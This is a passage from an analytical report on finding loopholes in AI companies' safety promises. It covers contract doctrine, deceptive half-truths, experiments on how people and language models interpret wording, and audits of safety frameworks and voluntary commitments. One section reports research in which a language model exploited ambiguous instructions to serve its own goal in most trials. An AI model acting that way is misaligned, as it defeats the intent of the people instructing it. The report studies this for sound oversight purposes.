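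A rule costs more to write than a standard, but a standard costs more to enforce if there is a dispute. Scott and Triantis expect parties to use rules where a measure is likely to stay accurate whatever happens, to use standards where its accuracy depends on later events, and to combine the two. This is another legitimate reason for vague wording, besides the economic ones in the previous section.

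But they assume a court will choose the measures after hearing both sides, whereas an AI company usually chooses its own. A reader can ask the company who will choose the measure and whether they will publish it before the results are in.

Scott and Triantis also treat the burden of proof as something parties can design. In Akorn, Fresenius had to show that the facts justifying cancellation were more likely true than not. Akorn would have needed "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, to get an order forcing the sale.

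Safety statements also assign a burden of proof, often implicitly. If a company promises, "We will delay release if testing shows severe risk," it can still release the model when the tests are inconclusive or were never run. It can't do so if it promises, "We will release a model only if testing shows that it does not pose severe risk." With any conditional promise, it helps to ask what happens when nobody can prove anything either way.

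### Clauses that weaken a duty

Someone who promises a result is normally liable for missing it, even if they are not at fault. An efforts clause changes this to a duty to try. The American Bar Association's committee on mergers ranks the usual versions, from most to least demanding, as "best efforts", "reasonable best efforts", "reasonable efforts", "commercially reasonable efforts" and "good faith efforts". "Best efforts" requires essentially everything in a party's power. Laster explains that the cases give these distinctions little support. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2017 that both "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" required all reasonable steps, though its chief justice dissented and treated the levels as distinct.

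A reader therefore learns more by asking why the speaker promised only efforts. Merger lawyers generally promise results for things within their clients' control and efforts for the rest. Akorn had promised commercially reasonable efforts to carry on its business as usual. Laster did not blame Akorn for the destruction of a database and its backup, because the evidence did not show that this was within its control. But he held it responsible for cancelling regular audits and telling its IT department to put no resources into data-integrity projects. An AI company that promises "reasonable efforts to test every model before release" has weakened a duty that is almost entirely within its control, since it can delay the release.

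Adams (2023), in *The Word Material Is Ambiguous in Contracts*, points out that "material" is both vague and ambiguous. The word can mean anything more than trivial, or only something serious enough to end the deal. Akorn argued for a version of the second meaning when it interpreted its promise to comply "in all material respects", but Laster held that the phrase excused only small and nitpicky failures. If an AI company skips one of twelve required tests and then says it followed its safety policy in all material respects, readers need to know which meaning it intends. Adams notes that "significant" has the same double meaning.

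Words about intent and knowledge limit a promise to certain states of mind, of which American criminal law commonly distinguishes four. Suppose a company releases a model that helps someone attack a water system. The company acted purposely if it wanted the attack to happen, and knowingly if it was practically certain that the release would lead to one. It acted recklessly if it was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and released the model anyway, and negligently if it should have noticed such a risk but did not.

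A company that promised only to "not knowingly enable attacks" would have kept its word in the reckless and negligent cases. The promise also gives the company a reason to avoid testing, since it can't know the result of a test it never ran. In contract cases such as Joyner, courts partly avoid this problem by considering what a party had "reason to know". A reader can ask what the speaker would have to know before the promise applied, and whether the speaker has also promised to find out.

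The phrase "consistent with applicable law" has different effects in different statements. In "We will share test results with other developers, consistent with applicable law," it excuses the company from sharing when the law forbids it. But in "We allow government uses consistent with applicable law," it adds no restriction beyond those already in the law. If the legislature repeals one of them, it also drops out of the company's commitment. The Akorn agreement explicitly assigned the risk of a change in the law to Fresenius. A public statement that relies on existing law usually leaves this risk with the public without saying so. A reader can test whether the speaker has promised anything of its own by imagining that the relevant law has been repealed and checking what the statement would still require.

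The phrase "in our sole discretion" lets the speaker make the decision and removes the standard for judging it. If a company promises "reasonable safeguards", critics can argue that a particular safeguard was unreasonable. But if it promises "such safeguards as we, in our sole discretion, consider appropriate", they can argue at most that the company did not honestly consider its safeguards appropriate. A reader can check for this loophole by asking whether any evidence could show that the decision was wrong.

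### When the statement is not a contract

Most public safety statements are not contracts, and a court may also dismiss one as puffery, meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that nobody would reasonably rely on it. "We are deeply committed to safety" would probably count. But exaggeration is not always a defence. The FTC rejected a puffery defence for calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made buyers more likely to believe the antenna was better than others.

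Other parts of the law consider the impression a statement gives. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it matters to their choices, and it presumes that safety claims do matter. When reasonable consumers could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false reading, even if the other is true. The FTC judges the "net impression" of the whole advertisement, so accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline. It can also act against an opinion that the speaker doesn't honestly hold.

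The FTC's test is close to the way a reader looks for loopholes, but it concerns what people buy and use, so it doesn't cover a ministry's assurance to voters. It also fits descriptions better than promises, because a company that meant its promise and changed its mind a year later may not have misled anyone when it made the promise.

Securities law protects investors from half-truths, which are accurate statements that leave out something critical. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. An international rule was about to limit ships' fuel to 0.5% sulphur. The company did not discuss the rule in its offering documents, and its shares later fell about 41% when it announced a drop in storage contracts.

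The justices held unanimously that investors cannot sue for a "pure omission" under Rule 10b-5(b). They must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake has made a pure omission, while one who tells them only that he had dessert has told a half-truth. The justices did not decide when a statement becomes misleading enough to count as a half-truth. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still act against companies that leave out information its rules require.

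An AI company that says nothing about its biological tests has made a pure omission. If it announces that its model "passed our cybersecurity tests" without mentioning that the same model failed the biological ones, it has told a half-truth, and investors might have a case. A reader can look for half-truths by asking which one extra fact, if true, would most change the impression a statement gives, then asking the company about it.

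Not every law against false statements covers misleading ones. In Thompson v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court held that a criminal statute against knowingly making "any false statement or report" does not cover statements that are misleading but true, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* explains. Mermelstein cites the justices' example of a surgeon who truthfully claims to have performed an operation a hundred times but doesn't mention that all but one of the patients died. A company can therefore deny making any false statements without denying that it misled people.

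### Rulings on claims about AI

Investors have begun to test these doctrines on AI companies. Alston & Bird (2025) counted 34 securities class actions over AI filed since 2023. Judges had ruled on motions to dismiss in nine of them, and the cases were no more likely than average to survive.

Lawsuits over statements that are general or about the future have tended to fail. In Lamontagne v. Tesla, investors sued over statements about the timing, safety and capability of the company's self-driving technology. According to the Daily Journal, the court dismissed the suit because many of the statements were forward-looking, puffery or accompanied by adequate warnings. The same court, a federal one in northern California, dismissed a suit against the software company GitLab in August 2025, according to the consultancy Keystone. The investors had cited the statement "we already have 14 AI features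 available to our customers", which sounds specific and checkable. The court held that the statements in the case were either forward-looking or puffery, and that the investors had not shown falsity or intent.

Two rulings from 2026 went the other way. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that a company may be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that a federal judge in New York let part of a suit against the healthcare company CVS proceed. The surviving claims, which the investors have not yet proved, are that CVS told half-truths about the effects of its use of AI.

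SEC examiners have also made companies' representations about AI one of their priorities for 2026, according to Cooley's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026).

None of these rulings concerned a frontier safety framework, and a handful of cases can't show where courts will draw the line between fact and puffery. But so far, a false claim that a product already works looks riskier for a company than a loose one about safety or future plans. A reader can ask the company whether it means a particular sentence as a statement of fact. A company that would call the sentence puffery in court will probably avoid saying yes.

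## Experiments on how people and language models read open wording

To find a loophole, a reader has to know what most of the audience takes a statement to mean. Few readers can ask the audience, so most rely on their own understanding and assume that other people share it. This is risky because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, which psychologists call false consensus bias. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) cites a 1977 experiment in which students who preferred brown bread guessed that 52% of students did too, while students who preferred white bread guessed that about 37% preferred brown.

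### How well readers judge agreement

Solan and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with the wording of insurance policies. They approached 120 people at a concession stand in a park and gave each one of two short stories. In the first, workers who tested sandblasting equipment fell ill after breathing contaminated sand, and participants had to say whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the second, dynamite at a building site shook a house a quarter of a mile away, and participants had to say whether "earth movement" had damaged it. Courts had disagreed about similar cases. Participants then estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer.

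For half of the participants, answering yes meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer did not have to. The answers did not differ significantly between the two groups, so people were apparently not just siding with the policyholder.

The researchers also gave the stories to 64 state and federal judges at a conference and asked how many other judges would agree with them. The table leaves out people who could not decide.

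| Story | Readers | Answer | Share who gave it | Agreement they expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | Laypeople | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| Pollution | Laypeople | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Pollution | Judges | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| Pollution | Judges | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Earth movement | Laypeople | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| Earth movement | Laypeople | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Earth movement | Judges | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
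| Earth movement | Judges | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |

On average, laypeople overestimated how many others agreed with them by 19.4 points in the pollution story and 23.5 points in the earth movement story. Judges overestimated it by 25.9 and 15.0 points. The 22 judges who decided that the second story involved no earth movement estimated agreement almost exactly, while the seven who decided that it did were about 48 points too high. Both groups expected roughly the same level of agreement, so judges in the minority had no way of noticing that they were in it.

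Of the 60 laypeople who read the pollution story, 54 were at least moderately confident in their answer, although no answer had a majority. Solan and colleagues argue that disagreement among disinterested readers is better evidence that wording is unclear than one reader's confidence is that it is clear.

They explain the disagreement by how people sort things into categories. Everyone agrees that a table is furniture, but some people would leave out a lamp. In the same way, people agree about typical cases of pollution and disagree about unusual ones. For an AI model, general availability is a typical release, and the preview for forty customers is a less typical case, like the lamp. A critic who is certain the preview counts as a release may be in the minority, and so may an employee who is certain it doesn't.

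In another experiment that Solan and colleagues describe, students showed false consensus bias even after the researchers had warned them about it. Experienced drafters also have an advantage over their readers. Insurers learn from past lawsuits which unusual cases divide people, while customers rarely think about those cases when they buy a policy. Solan and colleagues therefore suggest that insurers should have to point out these cases in the policy, perhaps with examples. An AI company that has already answered journalists' questions about customer previews could likewise point out that case in its next safety policy.

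The original experiment covered only two terms, and its lay participants all came from one park. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version with 25 insurance terms. They recruited 1,380 people from an online panel and excluded 42. Each person read one story that the researchers thought the insurance clearly covered, one that they thought it clearly did not, and one that they expected to divide people. In one set of stories, Tom has insurance against "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In one version the wind damages his roof directly, in another it drives waves from a lake into his house, and in the third he drops a toolbox on the roof because his phone rings while the wind is blowing.

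In the stories meant to divide people, participants overestimated agreement by an average of 15.3 points. The researchers also misjudged some of their own stories. Participants accepted 89% of the claims that were meant to be clearly covered but rejected only 72% of those meant to be clearly excluded, perhaps because some sympathised with the policyholder. The researchers acknowledge that they probably showed false consensus bias too when they wrote the stories.

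The bias varied considerably between stories. In some stories where most people agreed, participants slightly underestimated the agreement. A reader therefore cannot reliably correct a guess by subtracting the average bias of 15 points.

### When judges call the wording plain

How much people disagree depends heavily on the wording researchers choose. The first experiment, in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025), used terms that had already divided courts. They came from 180 real disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text. In most of them the judge had relied on a canon, a rule of thumb for reading legal texts, such as the rule that a list excludes whatever it leaves out. For example, one law banned people from letting any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose on enclosed land, and participants had to say whether it also banned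 letting a turkey run loose.

Each of the 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 laypeople answered eight such questions. On average, 75% of laypeople and 77% of lawyers chose the more popular reading. The judge's reading matched that of most laypeople in 139 of the 180 cases. Judges who claimed that a text had a plain meaning therefore usually read it as the majority did, but around a quarter of readers still disagreed with the majority. Martínez excluded cases in which judges had found the text ambiguous, and agreement would probably be lower in those.

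These participants often expected too little agreement. In 63% of trials, laypeople correctly judged whether most other laypeople shared their reading. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always assumed that most people agreed with them. So false consensus bias is mainly a danger when wording divides people. With clearer wording, a reader may flag a disagreement that hardly exists.

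Lawyers correctly predicted the majority view among laypeople in only 56% of trials, little better than tossing a coin, even though Martínez offered $500 for the best predictions. They predicted the majority view among other lawyers in 73%. In 34 of the 180 cases, most lawyers also chose a different reading from most laypeople. A company's legal team may therefore sincerely but wrongly believe that the public understands a safety statement the way the team does. Lawyers who review the statement for a campaign group may make the same mistake.

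### Readers who want one side to win

People who judge a safety statement often have a view of the company or of AI regulation. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, tested how such preferences affect interpretation. They surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most in their first semester, using disputes from the U.S. Supreme Court. In one, a man had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and the question was whether he had "used" a firearm in a drug offence.

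Students first said which side they wanted to win as a matter of policy, then had to set that preference aside and interpret the law. The researchers asked some which reading better fitted the law's ordinary meaning, some which reading its drafters had intended, and others which reading ordinary readers of English would think fitted better.

The difference was largest in a case about whether someone who sold pornographic films had to know that a performer was under eighteen. When students were asked for their own view of the ordinary meaning, 85% of those who strongly wanted the government to win chose the government's reading, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When the question was about ordinary readers, the figures were 37% and 40%.

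The researchers scored both preferences and interpretations on four-point scales that ran from the defendant's side to the government's. Across the four cases they report in detail, a one-point change in a student's preference went with a change of about 0.53 points in the student's own reading, 0.48 in their view of the drafters' intent, and 0.21 in their view of how ordinary readers would understand the text. Asking about ordinary readers therefore removed about three fifths of the effect, though some remained, especially in a case about false statements to the government. Asking students to predict a court's decision did not help, because they tended to predict the result they wanted.

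Farnsworth and colleagues suggest that students assume lawmakers and judges share their good sense, but consider ordinary readers a little less sharp than themselves. Whatever the reason, a reviewer who asks "What would most people think this rules out?" is less likely to hear a political opinion than one who asks "What does this rule out?" This helps when a company's critics and employees have to discuss the same sentence.

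The answers may still be wrong. The students' guesses about ordinary readers became more alike, but the researchers did not compare them with ordinary readers' actual views. Lawyers were bad at predicting laypeople's views in the later experiment, so a group of reviewers could easily agree on a mistaken guess.

### Settling meaning by survey

Reviewers can ask a sample of the audience what the wording means instead of guessing. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, propose that courts resolve disputes over contracts by showing the disputed wording to a large, representative group of people and adopting the meaning that a majority supports. They tried the method on five real cases in which courts had struggled. Courts have accepted similar surveys for decades in trademark and unfair competition cases.

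A lot of money can depend on how a few judges read a contract. In *How To Interpret A Contract?*, Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2018) mention a California appeal over a contract with Los Angeles's transit authority, in which the judges rejected the lower court's interpretation and reversed a $93 million judgment. During a Supreme Court argument that Martínez quotes, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that a poll of 100 ordinary English speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle questions of ordinary meaning.

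A sample of 100 people can reliably show only large differences in how the public reads a statement. If half of the public holds a certain reading, a random sample of 100 will usually put the figure between 40% and 60%. This is enough to tell an even split from a 70% majority, but not from a 55% one. A sample of 1,000 narrows the range to between 47% and 53%.

Surveys can also test whether different wording would have been clearer, which Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz consider one of their main uses. Suppose researchers show one group the invented promise about severe risk, and a second group the same promise with "including to selected customers" added after "release". Both groups then learn that the company gave a severe-risk model with no safeguards to forty customers, and say whether it broke its promise. If 70% of the first group and 95% of the second say it did, the added words raised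 the share by 25 percentage points.

Unlike a court, someone reviewing a safety statement doesn't have to choose one meaning. It is more useful to report what percentage of people hold each reading. If 45% of the public thought the promise ruled out previews, that would not be the ordinary reading, but millions of people might be relying on a protection they did not have.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. In the pollution story, 45% of laypeople but only 12% of judges answered yes. A survey of AI engineers may be similarly misleading about how the public reads "release", so a statement with several audiences needs to be tested on a separate sample of each.

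Even a good survey doesn't reproduce how people normally read a safety statement. Participants see the wording next to the disputed case and have to answer at once. Someone who reads a company's promise in the news has probably never thought about customer previews, and may have no view on them until the dispute starts. The insurance experiments also used invented policyholders and insurers, whereas readers may already trust or distrust an AI company. Researchers write their test sentences to learn how people read them, while a company may have commercial reasons for its wording. A survey can estimate how an audience divides over a sentence, but not what the company meant, whether it left the gap on purpose or whether it will use it.

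### True statements that mislead

Readers can agree on a statement's literal meaning and still form a false belief from it. Paltering is the use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate. When discussing the offer, the recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials had interviews. This is true, but it suggests that the recruiter has other good options. Claiming that three other people could have the job would be a plain lie. If the candidate said there must be many other qualified people and the recruiter kept quiet, that would be a lie by omission.

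The researchers carried out two pilot studies and six experiments, mainly on negotiation. They found that paltering was common and that many negotiators preferred it to making false statements. Negotiators who paltered did about as well as those who lied, and tended to get more out of a deal than those who told the truth. But they were also more likely to reach no deal, and they damaged their reputations if the other side found out.

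People who paltered thought it more ethical than lying because they had said nothing false, but the people they misled judged it about as harshly as a lie once they learned the truth. Those misled also judged it more harshly when it answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered it. If a company is asked about outside testing and replies "We work closely with outside experts" when no expert tested the model, its staff may therefore feel that they were honest, while whoever asked is likely to feel deceived.

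Other researchers have since questioned the data in several papers by one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, who denies wrongdoing. On Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49* page, her four co-authors could say who had collected the data for this paper. Three answered that Gino was involved only in the second pilot study, which would mean she did not help collect the data for any of the six main experiments. The fourth, Richard Zeckhauser, answered "don't know" for every study. Todd Rogers still had the data from the second pilot and posted them online.

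People disagree about whether someone who palters has lied. Solan and colleagues describe an experiment in which the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay gave 67 people several short stories. In one, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Of the participants, 27% thought Mary had lied and 63% thought she had not. A critic who accuses a company of lying may therefore start an argument about the word "lie". It is safer to name the false belief that the statement encouraged and the fact that contradicts it.

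People expected a child who used a loophole to be treated leniently, except in moral matters. That leniency may not extend to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Negotiators who paltered had little advantage over liars once the other side knew the facts, so a company that keeps to the letter of its promise may not get the credit it expects. But these experiments all studied individuals. Several people usually work on a company's statement, and the one who knows the facts may not have written it, so the public may divide the blame differently.

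### Language models as test readers

Surveys take time and money, and a company's safety policy may contain hundreds of sentences. If a language model could predict how people would read each sentence, it could help decide which ones to test. Waldon and colleagues tried this kind of prediction with text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, by asking it how many people out of 100 would accept each insurance claim. Without any examples, it answered "ninety" 64% of the time and "eighty" 34% of the time, and its predictions explained only 19% of the variation in people's answers. This rose to 33% when the researchers included nine examples with the correct figures.

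The model's mistakes could be large. In one story, lightning hits a power plant and cuts off the electricity. A man takes a candle up to his attic, drops it and burns most of his roof. Only 3% of participants thought his insurance against "damage caused by a storm" covered the fire, but even with the examples the model most often answered "ninety".

Later models did better. In the experiment on plain meaning, Martínez found that GPT-4 correctly predicted the reading most laypeople would choose in 74% of trials, compared with 63% for laypeople and 56% for lawyers. The best model scored 70% at predicting lawyers' readings, slightly below the lawyers themselves. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are now a historical baseline.

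A reviewer would learn little about how readers differ by asking a model the same yes-or-no question 100 times and treating the answers as a poll. The models gave the same answer about 97% of the time, even where a quarter of human readers disagreed, and turning up the setting that makes answers more random hardly changed this. Martínez got much better estimates by asking directly what percentage of people would choose each reading, and better ones still by including examples of how people had answered.

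In *Generative Gap Filling* (August 2026), Arbel and Hoffman used newer models and a harder task. They took real contracts, hid one clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers had to work out the result from the rest of the contract. In one case, a musician slips, falls and has to cancel a concert, and the question is whether the booking agency still earns its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

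Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would average 25%. On questions about three contracts, 465 laypeople averaged 55%, and 48 lawyers and judges averaged 59%. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 88%. The models then scored 87% on a separate set of 119 recent contracts.

Much of this success came from knowing what contracts usually contain. When Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the titles of the three original contracts, they still scored 68%. In the larger set, the models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial rule, but only 60% when it did not. These figures are approximate because a model sorted the clauses into the two groups. All six models failed on the same five contracts, and in each the hidden clause reversed a common rule. One of these clauses allowed a company to sublicense its rights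 to anyone without the original owner's consent.

Loopholes often lie where a text leaves out a protection that readers expect. A language model may miss such a loophole because it treats the protection as present, as it is in similar policies. Asking several models is a weaker check than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Predicting a missing clause is only part of finding a loophole. It requires only the most likely meaning, but a loophole depends on a less likely one that the company could still defend.

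### Exploiting a loophole and finding one

Language models can act on a less likely meaning of an instruction. In their 2025 experiments on loopholes, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin gave models a goal of their own and an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, responded with a loophole in 318 of 480 trials, or 66%. Much stronger models exist now, so this figure is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

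The task is also easier than reviewing a policy. The researchers had put an ambiguity into each instruction, and the model only had to use it. They had also given the model a goal that one of the readings obviously served. A reviewer has to search a long document that may contain no loophole, and work out what the company might want to do. The loophole may come from a missing sentence or a conflict between two distant sections, rather than from a single ambiguous word.

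False alarms also matter much more in a real review. In an invented example, a policy has 200 sentences, five of which contain a loophole. A model finds four of the five but also flags 10% of the other 195, so only four of its about 24 warnings are right. The trials with Llama could not measure false alarms, because every trial contained an ambiguity to exploit.

Software that searches only for vague words would probably raise even more false alarms. In 2018 Logan Lebanoff and Fei Liu trained programs to find vague wording in website privacy policies, using examples that people had marked. Such programs can save time on a long document. But most frontier safety frameworks contain phrases such as "as appropriate", and a list of these phrases doesn't show which of them would permit something the public thinks is forbidden.

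Programs that look for loopholes are hard to score because someone has to decide which loopholes are real. The audit of airline and retail policies described earlier found that the official answer was often only one of several valid readings. A model that gave a different answer might therefore have lost a point for finding a real gap.

A reviewer can partly avoid this problem by asking the language model to name a specific act with each warning, such as the company giving its model to forty customers. The reviewer can then check whether the text allows the act and ask a sample of readers whether they thought the company had ruled it out.

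## Scored reviews of AI safety policies and of kept commitments

Close reading and surveys can show what a single sentence rules out, but a reader has to compare many companies to judge whether a promise is unusually weak, or whether companies keep firm promises more often than loose ones. Some researchers have scored the wording of safety policies, and others have scored what companies did after making a promise.

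### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did their study for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, setting thresholds for them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions.

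A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely mentions it, 25% if it covers it partially with few details, and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. Scores of 75%, 90% and 100% are for increasingly thorough treatment. Firmer wording also scores higher, such as "we will" instead of "we may consider".

One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. Because the reviewers started from existing scores, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent sets of scores would have been. But the study gives a reason and supporting quotations for its scores, so readers can check them.

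One criterion is whether a company describes, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% because it listed specific catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50% because it gave a figure for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but nothing comparable for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind scored 10% for the phrase "heightened risk of severe harm", because it defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". Without those definitions, an outsider could not check whether a risk had become "heightened" the way they could check whether an attack had killed more than a hundred people.

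Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, which they describe as aspirational. They point out that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices.

Stelling and colleagues combined the best scores that any company had earned on each criterion to see what companies could achieve now. A company that matched the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Even this company would score only 39% on setting thresholds. The researchers suggest that companies could copy risk committees and internal audits from banks, but that good methods for measuring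 some AI risks may not exist yet.

The 54% figure shows that companies have been willing to write such promises, but it doesn't show that one company could carry them all out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers class as leading in AI capabilities. A company with less capable models may find it easy to publish an ambitious promise because it will probably never have to keep it. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

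### What the wording scores reveal and hide

No company scored above 50% on whether it binds itself to stop development when its safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI was one of four companies to score 50%, for committing to "halt further development" at its highest capability thresholds. xAI also scored 50%, although it wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

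OpenAI would break its promise by continuing past the threshold, whereas xAI could respond to any risk in any way and still comply with its text. A score combines several features of a passage, including how much detail it gives, so two passages with the same score can have very different loopholes.

Several companies also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so it would not apply if a rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

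Stelling and colleagues warn that such conditions could weaken standards across the industry. For example, two companies might each reserve the right to match the other's safeguards. If the first drops a test, the second may drop two, and then the first may drop another. Both could end up with almost no tests without breaking their policies. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

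Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it had changed this to "we may notify". It also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had promised that its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" through further testing, but changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell which body should have reviewed a decision.

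The researchers found no clear justification for these changes. They accept that a company may simplify its public text while keeping or even strengthening its internal practice, but outsiders cannot tell this apart from a real weakening of that practice.

Other organisations have compared the frameworks without scoring them. Stelling and colleagues cite METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, which has described the elements the policies share. Such a comparison is more useful than a percentage for finding out whether a clause is standard in the industry or unique to one company.

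SaferAI's scores also measure whether a commitment is present, not its quality. A company could score well for defining a threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model stays below it. It could also score well for promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor with little expertise or independence. Because the researchers assessed only the frameworks, a careful company that writes little may score below a careless one that writes a lot. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

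### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether all sixteen had kept their commitments.

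The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and answered yes or no to each one for each company. For example, they split the commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children" into four questions. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

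| | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The text of 12 safety frameworks | Published evidence of what 16 companies did |
| Method | 65 criteria, each on a seven-step scale | 30 indicators, each yes or no |
| Typical score | Median of 18% | Average of 53% or 54%, depending on the version of the paper |
| Highest score | Anthropic, 34% | OpenAI, 83.3% |
| Lowest score | Cohere, 8% | Apple, 13% |

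The two studies measure different things, so the audit's higher scores don't mean that companies do more than they promise. A yes-or-no indicator can be much easier to satisfy than a criterion that rewards detail. For instance, a company can earn a full point for advancing AI safety research whether it does a little or a lot. The indicators also don't show whether the company would have done the same research without the promise.

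A score of zero is equally hard to interpret. The company may have done nothing, it may have acted without publishing evidence, or the researchers may have missed a document. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. Wang and colleagues argue that companies that make public promises should also show publicly how they keep them. This is reasonable, but it means that the audit counts undisclosed compliance as no compliance.

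The problem is greatest for the commitment to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. The audit's yes-or-no questions covered cybersecurity, programmes for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had about eight yes answers between them, out of a possible 48 for all sixteen companies.

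Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, and some of the sixteen mostly don't develop their own models. The 17% average therefore shows that the public can't confirm companies kept this commitment, but it is poor evidence that eleven companies left their weights unprotected.

The commitments also had a loophole in their scope. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models that the commitments never covered. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. This closed the loophole for companies behind the frontier, but still left out any model no more powerful than the company's best.

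None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company had released a model within this scope. The audit is therefore closer to the ordinary reading, in which a company's promise to test its models covers all of them. A company with a low score could reply that, under the narrow reading, its commitment had not yet required it to do anything.

### Pledges to pause

Some of the most important promises in the frameworks are to stop developing or releasing a model if the company cannot make it safe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reports in the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their systems approach danger thresholds.

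Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns. The section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, so the index is not fully independent confirmation of SaferAI's findings. Each company's policy is a better check on the claim about pausing.

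Anthropic's changelog describes its earlier policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless" adequate safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also describes it as a commitment to pause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to delaying development and deployment in only two situations.

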